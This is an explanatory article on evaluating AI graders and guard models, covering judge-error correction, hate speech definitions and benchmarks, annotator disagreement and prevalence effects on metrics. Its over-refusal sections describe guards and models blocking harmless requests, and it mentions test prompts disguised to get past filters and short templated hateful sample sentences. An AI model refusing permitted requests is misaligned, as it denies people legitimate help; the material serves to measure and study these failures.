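Suppose a grader with a recall of 80% and a specificity of 95% flags 8% of a model's answers. The true hallucination rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.75 = 4%, half the flagged rate. Of 1,000 answers, 40 are hallucinated, and the grader flags 32 of them. It also wrongly flags 48 of the 960 sound answers, for a total of 80 flags.

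Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978, when Rogan and Gladen published it as a way to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to model graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). They use it to estimate the share of correct answers, so their "sensitivity" is the specificity used here.

This grader's uncorrected rate is too high when the true rate is below 20% and too low when the true rate is above 20%. Uncorrected rates can also make a large improvement look small. If a developer halves the true rate from 4% to 2%, the grader's figure falls only from 8% to 6.5%.

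A grader's errors also distort detectors' scores. A perfect detector would flag exactly the 40 hallucinated answers in the example. The grader labelled 80 answers as hallucinated, but only 32 of them are, so the detector's measured recall would be 32 / 80 = 40%.

### How many human labels the correction needs

To estimate the grader's recall and specificity, people label a sample of answers that the grader has also judged. The sample must include unflagged answers, since any missed hallucinations are among them.

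Both estimates are uncertain, and a confidence interval has to include that uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give a formula which, apart from small adjustments for limited samples, puts the 95% margin of error at

1.96 × √[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − h)² × S(1 − S)/m₀ + h² × R(1 − R)/m₁] / (R + S − 1)

Here *R* is recall, *S* is specificity, *n* is the number of answers the grader judged, and *m₀* and *m₁* are the numbers of answers that people labelled as sound and as hallucinated.

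Suppose the grader judges 2,000 answers, and people label a separate random sample of 200 and find 8 hallucinated. The corrected rate is 4%, with a margin of 4.5 percentage points, so the true rate could be from 0 to 8.5%. Most of the uncertainty comes from specificity. A one-point error in specificity changes the corrected rate by more than a point, because specificity applies to the 96% of answers that are sound.

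The 200 human labels alone would have given a better estimate. Eight hallucinations in 200 answers is also 4%, with a margin of about 2.7 points. The grader helps when it rarely flags sound answers. With a specificity of 99.5%, for example, the margin of the corrected rate would be about 2.1 points.

Lee and colleagues find the same limit in real data. They tested seven model graders on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini did improve on them on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. Correction still matters when reporting a grader's figures, because in Lee and colleagues' simulations, intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never contained the true value, while corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

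If evaluators can choose how many answers of each type to label, they should label more sound ones when hallucinations are rare. In the example, Lee and colleagues' rule gives a ratio of about six sound answers to every hallucinated one. An even split of 100 and 100 would widen the margin to 5.7 points.

A very small sample of labels can produce impossible estimates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) measured how often language models recommend items that are missing from a catalogue. For one film catalogue, the specificity estimate was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The paper also reports that its labelling form showed the grader's verdict, which may have nudged the human labellers into agreeing, a risk that hiding the verdict avoids.

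An alternative called prediction-powered inference starts from the human labels and uses the grader only to adjust them:

rate = human rate in the sample + λ × (share flagged in the whole test − share flagged in the sample)

Suppose people find that 4.5% of the sample is hallucinated, and the grader flags 9% of the sample but 8% of the whole test. The sample then probably has a slightly higher hallucination rate than the whole test. With a weight λ of 0.4, the estimate is 4.5 + 0.4 × (8 − 9) = 4.1%. A version called PPI++ chooses the weight that minimises the uncertainty. If the grader is poor, the weight approaches zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found PPI++ more precise than the older correction.

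The older correction has an advantage when the hallucination rate changes. A shop could measure its grader's recall and specificity once and reuse them next month, even if the assistant hallucinates more often by then. Lee and colleagues show that the corrected rate stays unbiased as long as the grader's recall and specificity stay the same. Prediction-powered inference can be biased here because it assumes that the labelled sample resembles the new answers.

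### When a grader treats two models differently

The correction assumes that a grader's error rates stay the same, but they often change when the model does. Suppose the shop measures the grader's specificity as 95% on its current assistant, then tries a new model whose longer answers are harder to grade, so that specificity falls to 92%. Both models hallucinate in 4% of answers. The grader flags 10.9% of the new model's answers, and correcting with the old values gives 7.8%, so the new model appears to hallucinate almost twice as often as the old one.

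*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that such errors can reverse a comparison between two models. Fiedler used questions with known answers, so he could check the grader's estimates against each model's true accuracy. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows the estimates with Mistral Large as the grader.

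| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ with separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made the result worse and still produced an interval that excluded zero. This happened because the correction divides by recall + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. The grader's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's, and dividing by a small J magnifies any mismatch in the error rates. PPI++ gave the right direction but overestimated the lead, and its interval did not contain the true value.

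Results on the mathematics questions were less extreme, with no clear difference in J between the models. The two models were practically tied, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, again with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting recall, specificity and J for each model, with confidence intervals, and treating a difference in J as a warning. Finding no clear difference in J does not prove that the models can safely share error rates.

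A grader's error rates do not always shift from one model to another. The study of recommendations used a grader from the same company as one of the four models it judged, which could have led to favouritism. The grader understated the rate by 4.1 points for that model and by 3.9 points for the others, so there was no sign of favouritism. However, this comparison covers only the net error, in which the grader's 8 false positives overall partly offset its 16 false negatives.

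When a grader's error rates are known only roughly, a range reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure. If the grader flags 8% of answers, with recall between 70% and 90% and specificity between 93% and 96%, the true rate could be anywhere between 1.2% and 6.1%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops a method that builds limits of this kind into the estimate.

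### When a test finds no failures

Some failures are so rare that a test may find none, such as an assistant inventing a safety recall. Finding none does not mean that the rate is zero. If the true rate is *p* and the answers are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

p = 3 / n

which is the upper limit of the rate with 95% confidence. No failures in 300 answers is thus compatible with a rate of up to 1%, and no failures in 3,000 with a rate of up to 0.1%. Showing that a failure occurs in fewer than 0.01% of answers takes about 30,000 answers without one. The earlier figure of 92,000 for the same rate is larger because it requires 99.99% confidence. If the test finds one failure, the limit rises to about 4.7 / n.

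The rule assumes that whoever checks the answers catches every failure. If a grader with 80% recall screens the answers and people review only those it flags, the limit becomes 3 / (0.8 × n), or 3.75 / n. The grader's specificity determines how many sound answers people have to review. At 95% specificity, it would flag about 1,500 of 30,000 sound answers.

The answers must also resemble those customers will receive and be independent of one another. Ten answers in one conversation often repeat the same mistake, so 3,000 answers from 300 conversations provide less evidence than 3,000 from separate conversations. A cautious evaluator would count conversations, which raises the upper limit from 0.1% of answers to 1% of conversations.

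## What counts as harmful content and hate speech

Evaluators compare a detector's output with labels that people have assigned, because they have no reference document that establishes whether a message is hateful, as they do when they check a claim about returns against a shop's return policy. The same detector can score well or badly depending on who labelled the messages and under what rules.

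### Where the labels come from

Labelling harmful content usually requires a written policy that defines what is harmful, annotators who apply it and a rule for settling disagreements. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. Two researchers judged each post separately under Bluesky's categories, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two had a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

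The researchers' labels often differed from Bluesky's decisions. They reviewed 1,000 posts that Bluesky had moderated and judged 16% acceptable. They also reviewed 1,000 posts that closely resembled moderated posts but that Bluesky had left alone, and judged 35% unsafe. If Bluesky's decisions had served as the labels, its system would by definition have made no errors. The researchers were not professional moderators, so their labels aren't necessarily better than Bluesky's decisions, but the labels are independent of the system under test.

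Dataset builders settle disagreements between annotators in several ways. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, counts 48 that use the majority's label, 27 that bring in extra annotators, 9 that discard disputed items and 8 that hold meetings. Discarding disputed items probably makes a test easier, since they tend to be the hard ones. More than half of the datasets include no information about who the annotators were.

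### Hate speech and related categories

"Harmful content" can mean anything an operator's policy forbids, but hate speech is narrower. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people because they belong to one. Following laws such as the UK's Equality Act, the paper defines protected groups by characteristics such as race, religion, disability, sex and sexual orientation.

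| Category | Meaning | Example | Is it hate speech? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | abuse of a protected group or its members as such | "I hate immigrants" | yes |
| Toxicity | rudeness or disrespect that drives people out of a conversation | "Only an idiot would ask that" | only if it attacks a protected group |
| Insult | a demeaning remark about someone | "You make me sick" | only if group membership is the reason |
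| Profanity | swearing, whatever the target | "F*cking hell, what a day" | not by itself |
| Dangerous instructions | information that helps someone cause harm | steps for building a weapon | no, and the wording may be polite |

Researchers define harmful content in different ways. *Guardians and Offenders* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts it into toxic content, harassment, offensive language and bias, and one text can belong to several of these categories. None of the four covers dangerous instructions, which may be what a chatbot operator fears most.

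A detector built for one category will look inaccurate when tested on another. Google's Perspective, a widely used moderation service, gives separate scores for "toxicity" and "identity attack". Only "identity attack" is close to hate speech, so a hate speech test that used the toxicity score would count correct detections of swearing as false alarms.

### Harmful prompts and harmful responses

A chat product has two texts to label, the user's prompt and the model's response. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from its guard model's training data. A user asks how to make a weapon at home, and the assistant says it can't help. The classifier must decide whether the response promotes physical violence, and the correct answer is no.

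Hate speech prompts and their responses also need separate labels. If a user asks the shop's assistant for a joke that demeans a religious group, the prompt is harmful. The reply "I won't write jokes that demean people for their religion" is harmless, although it mentions the same subject. If the assistant receives 50 such requests, declines 40 and writes 10 of the jokes, it has produced 10 harmful responses. An evaluator who copied each prompt's label onto its response would count 50, including the 40 refusals.

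Whether a response is a refusal is separate from whether it is harmful. A calm answer to an abusive customer is harmless but not a refusal, while a response that begins "I can't help with that" and then lists the steps for a dangerous act is harmful. Calvi and colleagues therefore use separate questions to train their classifier on refusals.

### Hard cases for the definition

The sentence "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful" quotes a hateful statement but attacks nobody, so it isn't hate speech. Neither is quoting a slur to condemn it. Researchers call this counter speech, and staff at organisations that monitor online hate told Röttger and colleagues that moderation systems often flag it.

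Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves without hostility, also fall outside the definition because they are not abusive. But the text alone may not show who is speaking, and members of the group may disagree about whether the use is acceptable. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) argues that taking the group's majority view, or only comparing insiders with outsiders, misses this disagreement.

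A speaker's dialect should not affect whether a remark counts as hate speech, because an inoffensive remark does not become abusive when made in another variety of English. However, *Who Speaks Matters* (Malik, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) found that signs of a speaker's linguistic identity could flip a language model's hate speech label, more often for some ethnicities than others. Larger models were more robust. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, reports that human annotators' political and racial attitudes also correlate with how toxic they find texts, including texts in African American English.

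The definition doesn't settle whether satire counts, so an operator has to write its own rule. A joke that repeats a stereotype may mock the people who believe it or the people it describes, and readers often disagree about which. Röttger and colleagues left humour out of their tests for this reason, and one person they interviewed called it "a value judgment thing".

A statement can also be hateful without any offensive words. "[Group] belong in a zoo" contains no slur or profanity, so a list of banned words would miss it.

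"Artists are parasites to our society" is as abusive as many hateful sentences, but it is not hate speech because artists are not a protected group. A threat against artists may still break a policy's rule on violence, so an operator should not assume that content is acceptable because it is not hate speech. The list of protected groups varies by country. For *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026), local experts included age for Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam but not for Indonesia, Malaysia or the Philippines, and vulnerable workers only for Thailand.

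### HateCheck and its successors

A single score on a large dataset can hide failures on particular kinds of content. HateCheck looks for these failures with functional tests, each a set of short sentences that tests one ability. Röttger and colleagues drew up 59 candidate tests from earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate. They kept 29 for which they could write sentences with a clear label. Of these, 18 cover kinds of hate and 11 cover harmless sentences that resemble it. For example, they paired "I hate immigrants" with "I love immigrants". Most sentences come from templates, so the same wording can be used for seven groups.

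At least four of five annotators agreed with the intended label for 99.4% of the sentences, and the final set has 3,728 sentences. The table shows the share of sentences that two commercial systems classified correctly in December 2020 and January 2021.

| Test | Correct label | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|
| "[Group] belong in a zoo" and similar | hateful | 85.0% | 0.0% |
| Slur used as an attack | hateful | 66.0% | 50.0% |
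| Reclaimed slur | not hateful | 28.4% | 18.5% |
| "No [group] deserves to die" and similar | not hateful | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Hate quoted in order to condemn it | not hateful | 15.6% | 79.8% |
| Abuse of an unprotected group, such as artists | not hateful | 62.9% | 98.4% |

SiftNinja did well on most harmless sentences because it flagged very little, including only 9% of the hateful ones. Perspective was right on 76.6% of all the sentences, but a program that flagged everything would have been right on 68.8%, because that share of the sentences is hateful. In the separate tests, Perspective rarely recognised when a sentence negated or condemned hate.

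Templates also show whether a model protects some groups less than others, because the sentences differ only in the group they name. One of two research models tested alongside these systems correctly classified 35% of the sentences about women, compared with 69% to 74% for each of the other six groups.

Passing a functional test shows that a detector lacks one particular weakness, and Röttger and colleagues warn against concluding more than that. HateCheck's sentences average nine words and have no surrounding conversation. Most are hateful, whereas the Bluesky researchers judged only 2.7% of randomly chosen posts unsafe. Overall accuracy on HateCheck is therefore a poor predictor of performance on live traffic.

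*Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to ten more languages with 36,582 sentences. Native speakers adapted the English examples, and the researchers dropped reclaimed slurs because most of the languages had no direct equivalent. They trained a model on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese data. Its macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and non-hateful text, was 84.7% on an ordinary Spanish test set but 69.5% on the Spanish functional tests. Accuracy on quoted hate ranged from 10% in Arabic to 61% in Polish.

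*SGHateCheck* (2024) added tests for Singapore's Mandarin, Malay, Tamil and Singlish, the local form of English. *SEAHateCheck* then added Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Ng and colleagues tested 12 language models in all eight languages. Without extra training, OpenAI's o3 had the highest F1 in each, from 80% in Thai to 89% in Indonesian. Counter speech was still the weakest area for the models in general, and they also often misjudged negated hate.

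### Who disagrees, and about what

A live product has to handle the disputed cases that HateCheck avoids. Studies show that annotators' backgrounds affect their judgements. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared toxicity ratings by members of the targeted group with ratings by outsiders. Outsiders gave lower ratings to content about Asian people but higher ratings to content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, so an evaluator can't correct for outsiders' views by making every label stricter.

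*Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found that ethnic background explains part of the polarisation in toxicity and hate speech labels. The differences in labels grew as groups became further apart on some characteristics, such as religion. But in *Who and What?* (2026), the only annotator characteristics with a consistent effect across three divisions of the data were whether the annotator was fine with seeing the particular post and whether they wanted it removed. These attitudes are so close to a toxicity rating that they explain little about why annotators rate posts as they do. They do suggest that demographics are a poor substitute for asking the person, and *Beyond Consensus* also warns against predicting an individual's label from a group's average.

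Even experienced moderators disagree about what to remove. *The Gray Area* (2026) examines cases in which Reddit's volunteer moderators took different actions on the same content. Language models matched the moderators' decisions to remove content more consistently than their decisions to approve it.

High average agreement can also hide disagreement over hard cases. When two language models gave different labels to the same Bluesky post, Majumdar and colleagues had two researchers independently judge which label was better. The researchers' agreement, measured by kappa, was only 0.27, compared with 0.81 for the original labelling.

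### Seven moderation systems on the same sentences

Automated systems disagree widely too. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared Perspective, dedicated moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, and four general language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. They generated more than 1.3 million sentences, including 958,500 hostile ones. Each hostile sentence combined "all" or "some", the name of one of 125 groups, a hostile phrase and usually an incitement to act. They used the same 7,668 hostile wordings for every group, so differences in how a system rated the groups could not come from the rest of the sentence.

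On a scale from 0 to 1, the seven systems' average scores for hostile sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. For sentences about "woke people", the averages ranged from 0.42, from OpenAI's service, to 0.94. The systems' scores were mostly similar for the worst slurs, but the standard deviation was above 0.2 for 98 of the 125 groups. Across all seven systems, hostile sentences averaged 0.82 when they concerned sexual orientation and 0.50 when they concerned interest groups such as animal rights activists.

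Positive sentences with slurs, such as "All [slur] are great people", produced some of the largest gaps. For slurs against Black people, Claude's average scores ranged from 0.86 to 1.00, while those of OpenAI's service ranged from 0.02 to 0.14. Mistral's service scored positive sentences about Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored them 0.03.

These figures show that the systems are inconsistent, but not which one is right, because the study did not compare the scores with human labels. The two researchers are now making that comparison, according to the Annenberg School for Communication, where they work. The scores are also not on a common scale. OpenAI's service appeared to flag sentences above 0.40 and Mistral's above 0.63, so only OpenAI's would flag a sentence it scored at 0.5. Two systems may also give a sentence very different scores and reach the same verdict.

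The systems may disagree partly because they were not all judging the same thing. Fasching and Lelkes deliberately gave the language models no definition of hate speech, and they used Perspective's score for toxicity, which is a broader category. An operator who specifies which groups are protected and how to treat slurs might see less variation. The systems tested are also old now, and the artificial sentences lack the context and coded language of real posts.

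### One label or the whole spread of votes

A single label is practical because a product has to show a message or block it, and recall can't be calculated until each message counts as harmful or acceptable. It also suits a company that wants everyone to apply the same written rule. *Web(er) of Hate* calls such rules prescriptive guidelines, as opposed to descriptive guidelines, which ask annotators for their own views. Under prescriptive guidelines, a dissenting vote may just be a mistake. When language experts reviewed the disagreements in Multilingual HateCheck, they found that most arose because annotators had not applied the guidelines.

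When labels are set by majority vote, the people a message attacks can be outvoted. Suppose 2 of 10 annotators belong to the targeted group and only they recognise a coded insult. The other 8 vote to label the message "acceptable", so a detector that correctly flags it is scored as having made a false positive. A clearer policy fixes this only if the people writing it know about the insult.

Keeping every vote preserves that information and makes a detector's errors easier to interpret. The shop's input check missed 10 of 50 harmful messages, but majority labels alone don't show how serious those misses were. If annotators had split 3 to 2 on all ten, the 80% recall would mostly reflect borderline cases, whereas if all ten were threats that every annotator recognised, the check would have a serious fault.

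Defenders of single labels can answer that the shop can't tell from a split vote what to do, and that carelessness and sincere disagreement look the same in a vote count. Separate labels for each demographic group don't solve the problem either, because members of a group disagree with one another. Reliable vote shares also require paying more annotators per message.

An operator can label each message according to its written policy, store the individual votes as well, and report recall separately for unanimous and disputed messages. For a company with a policy to enforce, this seems better than relying on the majority vote alone or recording the range of opinions without deciding on a label.

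### Policies supplied at run time

Many guard models learn a fixed list of harmful categories in training, but some newer classifiers take the operator's own policy as part of their input. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model that interprets a developer's written policy each time it classifies a text. Shieldstral takes a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text describes deliberate physical harm, and turns the probabilities of "yes" and "no" into a score. The same text can therefore be a violation under one question but not another.

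This makes the labels of a fixed benchmark wrong for some operators. Suppose a benchmark labels 50 messages harmful, 15 of them only because they contain swearing, and the shop's policy allows swearing. A classifier that applied the shop's policy perfectly would flag the other 35, so its recall on the benchmark would be 35 / 50 = 70%. A worse classifier that ignored the policy and flagged all 50 would get 100%.

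A benchmark score also depends on the policy's wording. According to OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the company tested its model on a 2022 dataset using its internal policies, one of which it adapted to account for later changes. For another public benchmark, it wrote a short prompt by hand. Different wording could have changed the same model's score on either one.

OpenAI tested its gpt-oss-safeguard model by giving it several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if the verdict was right under all of them. The larger version was correct on 46.3% of texts. Its accuracy on each policy could still be much higher, because if five independent verdicts are each right 86% of the time, all five will be right only 47% of the time.

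Benchmark designers can pair each text or image with a policy and label the pair. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) does this for images, with 2,000 test items made from 265 images and 28 policies. The same image can be acceptable under one policy and forbidden under another, so a classifier that ignores the policy will get many items wrong. Tests with only one policy can miss this weakness. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) reports that one image guard scored 84.6 on its own benchmark but 43.6 and 36.0 on two others.

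A classifier that accepts a custom policy can still apply it poorly. When Majumdar and colleagues added detailed rules and exceptions to Bluesky's category definitions, general models flagged roughly half as many posts and their F1 rose by up to 25%. With the full policy, Llama Guard 4, which was trained on a fixed list of categories, still flagged 7.5% of random posts, nearly three times the share that people judged unsafe. Shieldstral, which was designed for changing policies, flagged 34%. It had scored an F1 of 91.3% on its developers' own test of adaptability, but that test used a single question about one category at a time, while Bluesky's policy runs to about 3,000 words. A shop with a long policy should therefore test a classifier with the full text, on messages labelled under that version, and review the labels whenever the policy changes.

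## How detection of harmful content is scored

Many common measures of a guard model depend on the share of items that are harmful, which is usually far larger in test sets than in live traffic.

### The effect of prevalence

Suppose a guard model has a recall of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and screens 10,000 messages.

| Harmful messages | Caught | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
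| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 94.7% | 92% |
| 7% | 630 | 465 | 57.5% | 70% |
| 0.7% | 63 | 497 | 11.3% | 20% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 1.8% | 3% |

The guard is the same in every row. At a prevalence of 50%, nearly every flag is right, while at 0.1% a reviewer would read about 56 flagged messages to find one harmful one. The reason is visible in a formula for the flagged messages:

harmful / acceptable among flagged = (harmful / acceptable in traffic) × recall / false positive rate

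This guard has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, a ratio of 18. When 7% of messages are harmful, the ratio of harmful to harmless messages among those flagged is 7/93 × 18 = 1.35, so 57.5% of flagged messages are harmful. If only 0.1% of messages were harmful, the guard would need a false positive rate of 0.09% at the same recall for half its flags to be correct.

When every item in a test is harmful, a guard model can miss many of them and still get a high F1, because false alarms are impossible and precision is therefore 100%. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026), the documentation for one such model, lists an accuracy of 55% and an F1 of 71% on the benchmark MM-SafetyBench. Those figures fit a test with only harmful items, where the model missed 45% of them and F1 is 2 × 0.55 / 1.55 = 71%.

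### Measures for rare harms

A ROC curve stays the same when prevalence changes, as long as the kinds of harmful and acceptable messages stay the same. A precision–recall curve, which plots precision against recall at every threshold, changes with prevalence. For example, the precision of the shop's input check at a threshold of 0.5 would fall from 51% to 9% if the share of harmful messages fell from 5% to 0.5%.

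This makes the precision–recall curve the better choice when employees review what the detector flags, because precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. The test sample must then have the same prevalence of harmful content as the traffic. Researchers often report the area under the curve, called average precision. Random guessing gives an average precision about equal to the prevalence, so a score of 10% is poor on a balanced test, where guessing would score about 50%, but far better than chance when one item in 200 is harmful and guessing would score about 0.5%.

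If the system blocks flagged messages automatically, recall at a fixed false positive rate is more useful because it limits the share of legitimate customers the system turns away. This metric is also more useful for hallucination detectors. It requires a detector that gives a graded score.

Many guard models return only "safe" or "unsafe", so testing them gives a single point instead of a curve. For these models, recall and specificity are best reported separately. An operator can then put both into the formula above to estimate precision for its own traffic, which it cannot do with F1 alone.

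### A representative day of posts

*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measures detection on ordinary posts, using random samples of everything posted on Twitter on September 21, 2022. The samples contain 20,000 posts for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries, 240,000 in all. Three trained annotators labelled each post as hateful, offensive or neutral, and all three agreed on 93.4% of posts. On average, 0.7% of posts were labelled hateful. Posts labelled offensive were 2.5 to 19 times as common as hateful ones, depending on the sample.

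The detectors were Google's Perspective, publicly available hate speech classifiers and two small language models. Their average precision was 9.4% on the representative posts, compared with 40% on existing academic datasets and 87.2% on HateCheck's test sentences.

Much of that gap comes from how common hateful content is in each dataset. Random guessing would score about 0.7% on the representative posts but about 69% on the English HateCheck, where most sentences are hateful. Relative to chance, the detectors did better on real posts than on HateCheck. But the 9.4% score reflects the performance a moderator would see. The best detector did not reach both precision and recall above 50% in any sample, and Tonneau and colleagues conclude that these detectors make too many errors to remove posts without human review.

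The errors also show real weaknesses. Among the 50 highest-scoring posts in each sample, an average of 32% were offensive but not hateful. Some high-scoring neutral posts quoted hate speech to question it. Others were replies that could have been hateful, but nobody could tell without the rest of the conversation.

Human review helps, but catching more than 80% of the hateful posts would have required moderators to read at least 10% of all posts, or 5.1 million a day in English. At the average prevalence, a sample of 20,000 posts contains 140 hateful ones, and moderators would have to read 2,000 posts to find about 112 of them. If they read only 1% of posts, they would catch 20% to 40% of the hateful posts in most samples.

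These figures describe one day on one platform, and some samples contained very few hateful posts (31 for Kenya). The two language models had only 8 billion parameters each, and the platforms' private detectors may be better. Chat products also have different traffic. It is safer for an operator to apply HateDay's method and label a random sample of its own messages than to rely on HateDay's figures.

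### WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and XSTest

For guard models in chat products, the comparison that Artificial Analysis made with NVIDIA combines three public datasets.

| Dataset | Prompts used | Content |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 1,699 | synthetic and human-written prompts, some disguised to get past filters |
| ToxicChat | 5,083 | real prompts to a public chatbot demo, about 7% of them toxic |
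| XSTest | 450 | 250 safe prompts that contain alarming words and 200 unsafe ones |

The main figure is the equally weighted average of a model's three F1 scores. Equal weighting keeps ToxicChat, which supplies 70% of the prompts, from dominating the result, but it also gives one XSTest prompt roughly 11 times the influence of one ToxicChat prompt.

The average also combines F1 scores measured at different prevalences, and a change in prevalence can reverse which of two guards scores higher. The guard described above, with 90% recall and 95% specificity, would have an F1 of 92% on XSTest and 70% on ToxicChat. A more lenient guard, with 75% recall and 99% specificity, would score lower on XSTest (85%) but higher on ToxicChat (80%).

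Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models from Alibaba, shows the same reversal in practice. It labels texts "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe". Strict mode counts controversial texts as unsafe, and loose mode counts them as safe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives F1 scores for five of the models in Artificial Analysis's comparison, on two of the datasets used there.

| Guard model | ToxicChat | WildGuardTest |
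|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 68.9% | 88.9% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| WildGuard 7B | 70.8% | 88.9% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 69.4% | 54.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 53.8% | 76.4% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 51.3% | 73.0% |

Loose mode scores 14 points higher on ToxicChat but 3 points lower on WildGuardTest. ShieldGemma scores 18 points higher than Llama Guard 4 on ToxicChat but 19 points lower on WildGuardTest. The share of harmful content in each dataset explains only part of these reversals, because the datasets also follow different policies about what is harmful.

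Choosing the mode after seeing the results inflates a score. The report gives the 8B model an average F1 of 90.0% over seven English prompt datasets, using whichever mode scored higher on each. A product has to run in one mode, and the model averages 86.2% in strict mode and 86.3% in loose mode, both slightly below the 87.0% of a competitor, PolyGuard.

WildGuard may have an advantage on WildGuardTest because the same team developed both. *WildGuard* (2024) reports that six different base models trained on the team's data all had F1 scores between 88.2% and 89.5% on the test. These similar scores suggest that training on data that matched the test mattered more than the choice of base model.

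Artificial Analysis compared guard models in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes at least four of them. Artificial Analysis says it conducted the analysis independently, and it published every prompt it used. It ran most models, including NVIDIA's, with their developers' own templates. But it wrote the policies for gpt-oss-safeguard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma itself, which may have affected their scores. For instance, its policy for ShieldGemma covered more than the four categories the model's developer advertises.

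The top-ranked model can change with the collection of datasets used. IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that the company's Granite Guardian models took six of the top ten places on GuardBench, which combines 40 datasets.

### Over-refusal

Over-refusal means blocking or declining harmless requests. XSTest tests for it with safe prompts and unsafe ones that have similar wording but a different meaning. A pair in this style might be "How do I kill a frozen computer program?" and "How do I kill a person?" A guard that reacted only to the word "kill" would flag both.

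F1 is a poor measure of over-refusal. Flagging all 450 XSTest prompts would produce an F1 of 62%, even though 250 of them are safe. NVIDIA reports both an accuracy and an F1 of 85% for Nemotron 3.5 on XSTest prompts. If NVIDIA used the full set, the guard must have flagged about 191 of the 200 unsafe prompts and about 59 of the 250 safe ones. Because the published figures are rounded, the number of safe prompts flagged could be anywhere from 46 to 69. An operator who saw only the F1 would not know that the guard flagged roughly a quarter of the safe prompts. Artificial Analysis therefore also plots recall against specificity.

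A false positive rate depends on which safe items are in the test. NVIDIA ran Nemotron 3.5 on three sets of ordinary questions about images, assuming all were safe, and found false positive rates of 0.1%, 3% and 6%. XSTest is useful for finding a weakness, but a guard's false positive rate on it doesn't predict how many customers the guard will block. If 1% of a shop's harmless messages resembled XSTest prompts and the guard flagged 24% of those and 1% of the rest, its overall false positive rate would be about 1.2%.

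Developers use similar contrasts in training. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the Qwen team paired "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake" so that the model would not learn to treat the word "make" as a sign of danger. *GuardSet-X* (2025), a benchmark covering fields such as finance and law, includes harmless items designed to trigger false alarms. In its tests of 19 guard models, many models' F1 scores varied widely between categories of risk.

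The model behind a guard can over-refuse too. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that tests models on both harmful and harmless requests about the same subjects. It combines the share of harmful requests refused with the share of harmless ones answered, giving more weight to the first. The article points out that if the index counted only refusals, a model that refused everything would rank first.

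### A ranking by recall

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, a workshop paper by researchers at the AI company Domyn, ranks 14 guard models by recall, the share of harmful items they catch. It argues that missing harmful content is riskier than flagging safe content, so high precision cannot make up for low recall. By this standard, Qwen Guard, which caught 84% of the harmful items, is the best, and models such as gpt-oss-safeguard, which caught 25%, are dangerous.

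The table adds false positive rates, calculated from the paper's precision and recall. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four counts: true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. It is 1 when every verdict is correct and 0 when verdicts are no better than chance.

| Guard model | Recall | False positive rate | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard 4B | 84% | 46% | 75.6% | 0.40 |
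| Nemotron Safety 8B | 77% | 31% | 76.1% | 0.46 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 69% | 25% | 72.6% | 0.43 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 33% | 11% | 46.8% | 0.26 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 25% | 7% | 38.0% | 0.24 |
| Flagging everything | 100% | 100% | 70.7% | 0 |

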